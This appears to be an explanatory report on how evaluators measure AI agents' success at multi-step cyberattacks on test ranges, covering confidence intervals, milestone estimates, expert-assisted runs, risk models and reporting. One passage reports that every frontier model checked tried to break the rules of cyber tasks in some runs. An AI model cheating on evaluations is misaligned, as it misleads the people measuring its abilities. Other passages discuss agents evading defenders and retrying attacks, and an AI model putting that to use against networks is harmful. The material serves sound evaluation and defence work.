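*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark built on several open ranges, found that leading systems got past some of the protections on individual machines, but they left warning signals under defensive pressure and were far from reliable over whole attacks.

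### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

In December 2026, the NCSC's Peter Haigh called the Zero Energy result a significant step up. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he warned that the newest models could perhaps already compromise some UK company networks, but said the results do not "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team".

That caution is needed because the range had no security team, so the runs could not show whether one would catch a model. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An organisation with weaker protections and nobody watching could be an easier target than Zero Energy, while one with a capable security team could be much harder.

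Haigh's advice to organisations addresses each part of the calculation. Taking unnecessary systems off the internet removes routes of attack. Fixing weaknesses within hours instead of days, and protecting administrator accounts, makes each try less likely to succeed. Continuous monitoring raises the chance that defenders notice an attack, and a rehearsed plan for isolating machines raises the chance that they stop it. Haigh acknowledged that none of these measures is new but considers them more urgent than before. He also advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

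## How can evaluators measure success that is rare or nearly certain?

Calculations about retries, detection and cost start from a success rate. On AISI's ranges, that rate usually comes from about ten runs, so the true rate could be quite different.

| Runs finished | True success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 (Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones) | up to 26% |
| 3 of 10 (Claude Mythos Preview, The Last Ones) | 7% to 65% |
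| 6 of 10 (newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, The Last Ones) | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy) | 78% and above |

These are 95% confidence limits, calculated by a method whose ranges include the true rate at least 95% of the time. The limit for 0 of 10 comes from the chance of ten failures in a row, which is (1 − P)¹⁰ if the true rate is P. That chance falls to 5% when P reaches 26%, so the upper limit is 26%. The first and last rows give a limit on one side only, and the other two give limits on both sides.

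### Where small samples do the most harm

By the square-root rule, halving the failure rate at every step raises end-to-end success by at most 25 percentage points, from 25% to 50%. Evaluators can easily miss even that difference with ten runs per model, since the better model would finish no more runs than the worse one in about one comparison in six. They would need about 58 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At $85 a run, AISI's estimate for Opus 4.6, that would cost just under $5,000 per model.

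Two models' confidence intervals can overlap even when the models clearly differ. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs, while the best result in earlier tests was 7 of 10. The intervals overlap (roughly 0.3% to 45% and 35% to 93%), but if the two models were equally good, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. Kimi K3 also made less partial progress, reaching step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

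Evaluators need far more runs to measure success when it is rare. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds in fewer than 1% of runs, they would need 299 failures in a row, at a cost of about $25,000. For a limit of 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

Extra runs also add less information if they repeat the same few tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests coding agents four times on each of 69 software tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 17.8% of its runs and solved 24.6% of the tasks at least once. If all tasks were equally hard and the runs independent, it would have solved 54% of them at least once. The model must have tended to succeed repeatedly on some tasks and fail repeatedly on others. Treating the 276 runs as independent gives a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. If the four runs at each task always had the same result, the margin would be 9 points.

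AISI developed a statistical method called HiBayES for such data. It treats runs, tasks and subject areas as nested levels, each with its own uncertainty. Cyber ranges are an extreme case, because even dozens of runs on one range are weak evidence of how a model would do on another.

### When nearly every run succeeds

A model that finishes 90% of its runs has a 28% chance of finishing 12 out of 12, so a perfect score does not distinguish it from a model that almost never fails. Longer attacks would show the difference. If an attack were four times as long, with equally hard steps, a model with a 78% success rate would drop to 37%, while one with a 99% rate would drop only to 96%.

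Evaluators can also make a test harder by lowering the token budget. AISI explains that without its cap of 2.5 million tokens on narrow tasks, recent models succeed too often for it to calculate their time horizons.

Measuring one nearly certain step also takes a lot of work. To show that a step fails less than 0.2% of the time, evaluators need about 1,500 tries without a failure. For the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues could estimate the error rate by testing a random sample of moves, because they knew the correct position before each move and the correct answer after it. They acknowledge that other problems may not allow such an efficient estimate. On a network, someone has to build and check a realistic starting state for every step.

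### Starting the agent partway through

If evaluators start every run at the first step, they cannot measure success on later steps that no run reaches. According to AISI, the best single run among the seven models it tested up to February 2026 completed 22 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, so no run got past step 23 and the last nine steps went untested.

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) proposes a milestone method as a solution. Evaluators divide a task into ordered stages and start the agent at the beginning of each one, as if it had already completed the earlier stages. They then multiply the success rates, applying the product rule with each conditional probability measured separately.

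Suppose an attack has three stages and the agent gets 20 tries at each.

| Stage | Successes in 20 tries | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain control of a second machine | 4 | 20% |
| Reach the protected part of the network | 5 | 25% |
| Copy the records out | 4 | 20% |

The estimated end-to-end success rate is 20% × 25% × 20%, or 1%. If that is the true rate, 60 runs from the beginning would have a 55% chance of producing no successes. They would reach the second stage only about 12 times and the third about 3 times. The milestone method spreads the tries evenly across the stages, which reduces the typical error from about 1.3 percentage points to 0.8, though that is still large for an estimate of 1%.

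### When the milestone estimate is too low

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) treats the method as a Monte Carlo estimator, which estimates a quantity from repeated random trials. Its estimates can be wrong because of variance, the scatter between sets of trials, or bias, an error in one direction that more trials do not remove. The paper proves that dividing a task into milestones does not increase the variance, as long as every successful run must pass the milestones in order.

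To check whether the milestone estimate was biased, the researchers gave agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo ten tasks in programming, logic and mathematics. They ran each task 100 times from the beginning and each milestone 100 times, then compared the estimate with the share of full runs that succeeded.

The milestone method worked well when a run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The observed success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on only one task. When only the final answer counted, the observed rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the estimates were too low. On one task about quantities of freon, a refrigerant gas, the agent reached the right answer in 91% of runs, but the milestone estimate was 56%.

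The agents found solutions that the milestones did not cover. In one case, Højmark and colleagues expected a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the model used marathons per hour. They chose highly sequential tasks, which should favour the method, so they expect a larger bias on open-ended tasks.

Underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it. If the agent in the three-stage example could also reach the records by a separate route that works 5% of the time, its true success rate would be about 6%, but the milestone estimate would still be 1%. The method suits The Last Ones, where AISI built the intended route, better than Zero Energy, which had no planted route to divide into stages.

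### When a clean start makes the estimate too high

Evaluators who start an agent at a late stage are likely to give it a working network, accurate notes and an unused budget. An agent that got there by itself may have few tokens left, a cluttered record, or a mistaken belief that later causes it to fail. If half of the agents that reached the third stage in the example had such a problem and always failed, the true success rate there would be 10% instead of 20%, and the estimate for the whole attack would be twice the true rate.

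On one of the ten tasks, the estimated success rate depended heavily on the solution used to start the second stage. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to modify a program, run it, and modify it again according to the output, and it finished 1 of 100 runs. When the researchers started the second stage from the model's own successful first-stage solutions, of which there were only seven, all poor, the estimate was 0.1%. When they started from a solution written by a person, it was 4.3%. One success in 100 runs is compatible with true rates from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so it does not show which estimate was closer.

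Højmark and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from the study of rare events in engineering and physics. Researchers there often use splitting, in which they save the state of each run that gets past a stage and start several new runs from it. On a cyber range, evaluators would have to save the network, the agent's record and its remaining budget together. The new runs would also start with any problems that a clean start would have removed. Enough runs must still get past each stage, because a few unusual ones can distort the estimates for all later stages.

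### Letting an expert choose the next action

Sometimes an agent fails every try at a milestone, which leaves no success rate to multiply. For these cases, Phuong and colleagues used expert best-of-N. At each turn, the model proposes N possible actions, and the evaluators rank them by the probability the model assigns to each. A human expert then goes down the list and picks the first action that seems to make progress.

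The further down the list the expert goes, the more help the agent has received. If the expert picks action number i, the method counts this as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which is equivalent to multiplying the agent's estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

Højmark and colleagues point out that the method halves the estimate at each turn, even when the model's first choice is right. An agent that needed no help over ten turns would have an estimated success rate of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. In their experiments, the estimates were too low on every task and had little connection with the true rates. On a trivial task, repeatedly doubling a number, the agent succeeded in 96% of runs, but the estimate was 0.4%, or about (1/2)⁸, which is what the method gives for eight first choices in a row.

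They describe the method as a flawed form of importance sampling, in which researchers make a rare event more common and then correct for the change. The correction should compare the probability of an action when the model acts alone with its probability when the expert chooses. A fixed penalty for each place on the list does not measure this difference.

The team also tried a simpler method in which the expert counts how many of ten proposed actions would make progress and uses that share as the success rate for the turn. These estimates were much closer to the true rates, though the researchers averaged only three runs per task. The method assumes that an agent never recovers from an action the expert rejects, which is often untrue in a network attack.

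Neither version is practical for measuring success across a whole cyber range, where a run may involve hundreds of actions. Expert help could still get an agent past a bottleneck step, which would let evaluators see how it handles later steps.

### What a record of failures rules out

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what evaluators can conclude when an agent fails every try at every milestone. It uses results that Phuong's team published for a task called "Implement paper", in which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed ten times at each of the four milestones. Phuong's team had concluded that the chance of completing one whole run was below 1 in 2,700.

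However, an attacker may make many attempts, and the risk then depends on how much progress each failure erases. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They counted each try at a milestone as one attempt.

| What happens after a failure | Attempts before the risk might exceed 1% |
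|---|---|
| The agent returns to the beginning | 169 (185 with a computer-assisted proof) |
| The agent keeps every milestone it has passed | 10 |

The table's figures start from an 8.8% chance of success at each milestone. An agent with that chance would still fail all 40 tries 2.5% of the time, so the record cannot rule it out. At 8.8%, the chance of four successes in a row is about 1 in 16,600. An agent that has to start again after each failure needs such a streak, which could begin at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the total risk is about 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in any positions, and it has about a 0.8% chance of getting them in just ten attempts.

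An intruder who keeps a foothold after a failed step is closer to the second case. Ten failures at each milestone are therefore weak evidence that a patient attacker would fail on an unmonitored network. They are stronger evidence if defenders remove the intruder after every failure.

Both results assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone during a real campaign than it was from the prepared start, which the paper calls the transport assumption. The milestone tests do not check this assumption, and it would be false if the agent learned from its failures. An unplanned route would break another condition of the calculation. Agents often found such routes in the tests by Højmark and colleagues, which is a reason to treat the limits with caution.

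### Multiplying estimates along an attack

Evaluators cannot ethically test some attacks from start to finish, such as an extortion campaign against real companies. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines estimates instead. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, led the project, which produced nine models of different attacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one launches per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does.

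The researchers selected stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 objectives, and assumed that an attack fails if any selected stage fails. For each stage, they wanted to estimate the chance of success given success at the previous one, for an attacker whose AI system can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of these chances.

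Nine security experts gave estimates for the model of a ransomware attack on small companies. For the other models, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

Errors in the stage estimates compound just as failures do. If an attack has eight stages and each truly succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 17% of the time. If the estimate for every stage is five percentage points too high, the estimate for the whole attack is 27%, and if every estimate is five points too low, it is 10%. If errors of this size are independent, they partly cancel, so the overall estimate would typically fall between about 14% and 20%. But experts who read the same reports and look at the same benchmark scores may well make the same mistakes, which do not cancel.

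Murray and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation to carry the experts' uncertainty through the model. They asked each expert for a range as well as a best guess, and turned the answers into probability distributions. In each simulated case, they drew all the values from a single expert's distributions, so an expert who was optimistic about one stage could remain optimistic about the next. This method captures the experts' stated doubts and disagreements, but not mistakes in the model's structure, such as a missing route or a stage that attackers can skip.

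Another weak point is how the study treats nearly certain stages. To save the experts' time, the researchers did not ask them for new estimates of any factor with a baseline probability of 85% or more. If an attack had five stages at 85% and AI raised each to 99%, the chance of passing all five would rise from 44% to 95%, but a model that kept the old values would not show this increase.

Some of the published results also show how small errors compound. In two of the nine models, expected damage was lower for attackers using 2025 AI systems than for attackers without AI. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who expected the tools to cause some friction and often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline. Small reductions in several factors then multiplied into a large overall reduction.

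Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Their models are more useful for finding where people disagree, because two people who reach different totals can compare their estimates stage by stage. Data from cyber ranges could replace some of the guesses if evaluators publish results for each stage.

### What a useful report would give

Evaluators should report a completion rate with the number of runs and a confidence interval. AISI's charts for The Last Ones instead shade the area between the worst run and the best. Readers should not take this band for a margin of error, because it tends to widen as evaluators add runs, whereas a confidence interval narrows.

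Cheating can also distort the measured success rate by crediting a model with steps it never performed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model AISI checked tried to break the rules of the cyber tasks in some runs. The share of runs ranged from 7.8% to 14.1% by model, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes scores, but when success is rare, a single missed case could turn 0 successes in 10 runs into 1.

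Readers also need to know where the runs stopped. *Multi-step SWE* calls a run "on track" at a step if it has passed that step and every earlier one. This is stricter than counting passed steps. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, passed 56.8% of its steps but finished only 18.5% of its runs. If evaluators reported how many runs were still on track at each milestone of a cyber range, readers could calculate the conditional success rates directly. UK AISI and CAISI published similar milestone counts for ExploitBench, a set of 41 software weaknesses, but for The Last Ones they gave only averages and completed runs.

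A fuller measurement would also include success rates from prepared starts. The table shows invented results for a three-stage attack, with 20 whole runs and 20 tries from the start of each stage.

| Stage | Whole runs that reached it | Whole runs that passed it | Passed from a prepared start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 14 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| 2 | 14 | 7 (50%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| 3 | 7 | 3 (43%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

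The model finished 3 of 20 full runs, or 15%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 38%. Multiplying the success rates for each stage, measured from prepared starts, gives 21%. Most of the difference comes from stage 2, which the model passed more often from a prepared start than in the full runs. With so few runs, this could be chance, but it gives the evaluators a reason to check what the agents carried over from stage 1, including their remaining budget.

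Evaluators should report the budget and the cost alongside these figures. AISI already publishes the token limit and an estimated cost per run for some of its range tests. The cost per success should also have an interval. At $85 a run, 3 successes in 20 runs imply about $570 per success, but the interval on the completion rate implies a range of about $220 to $2,650.
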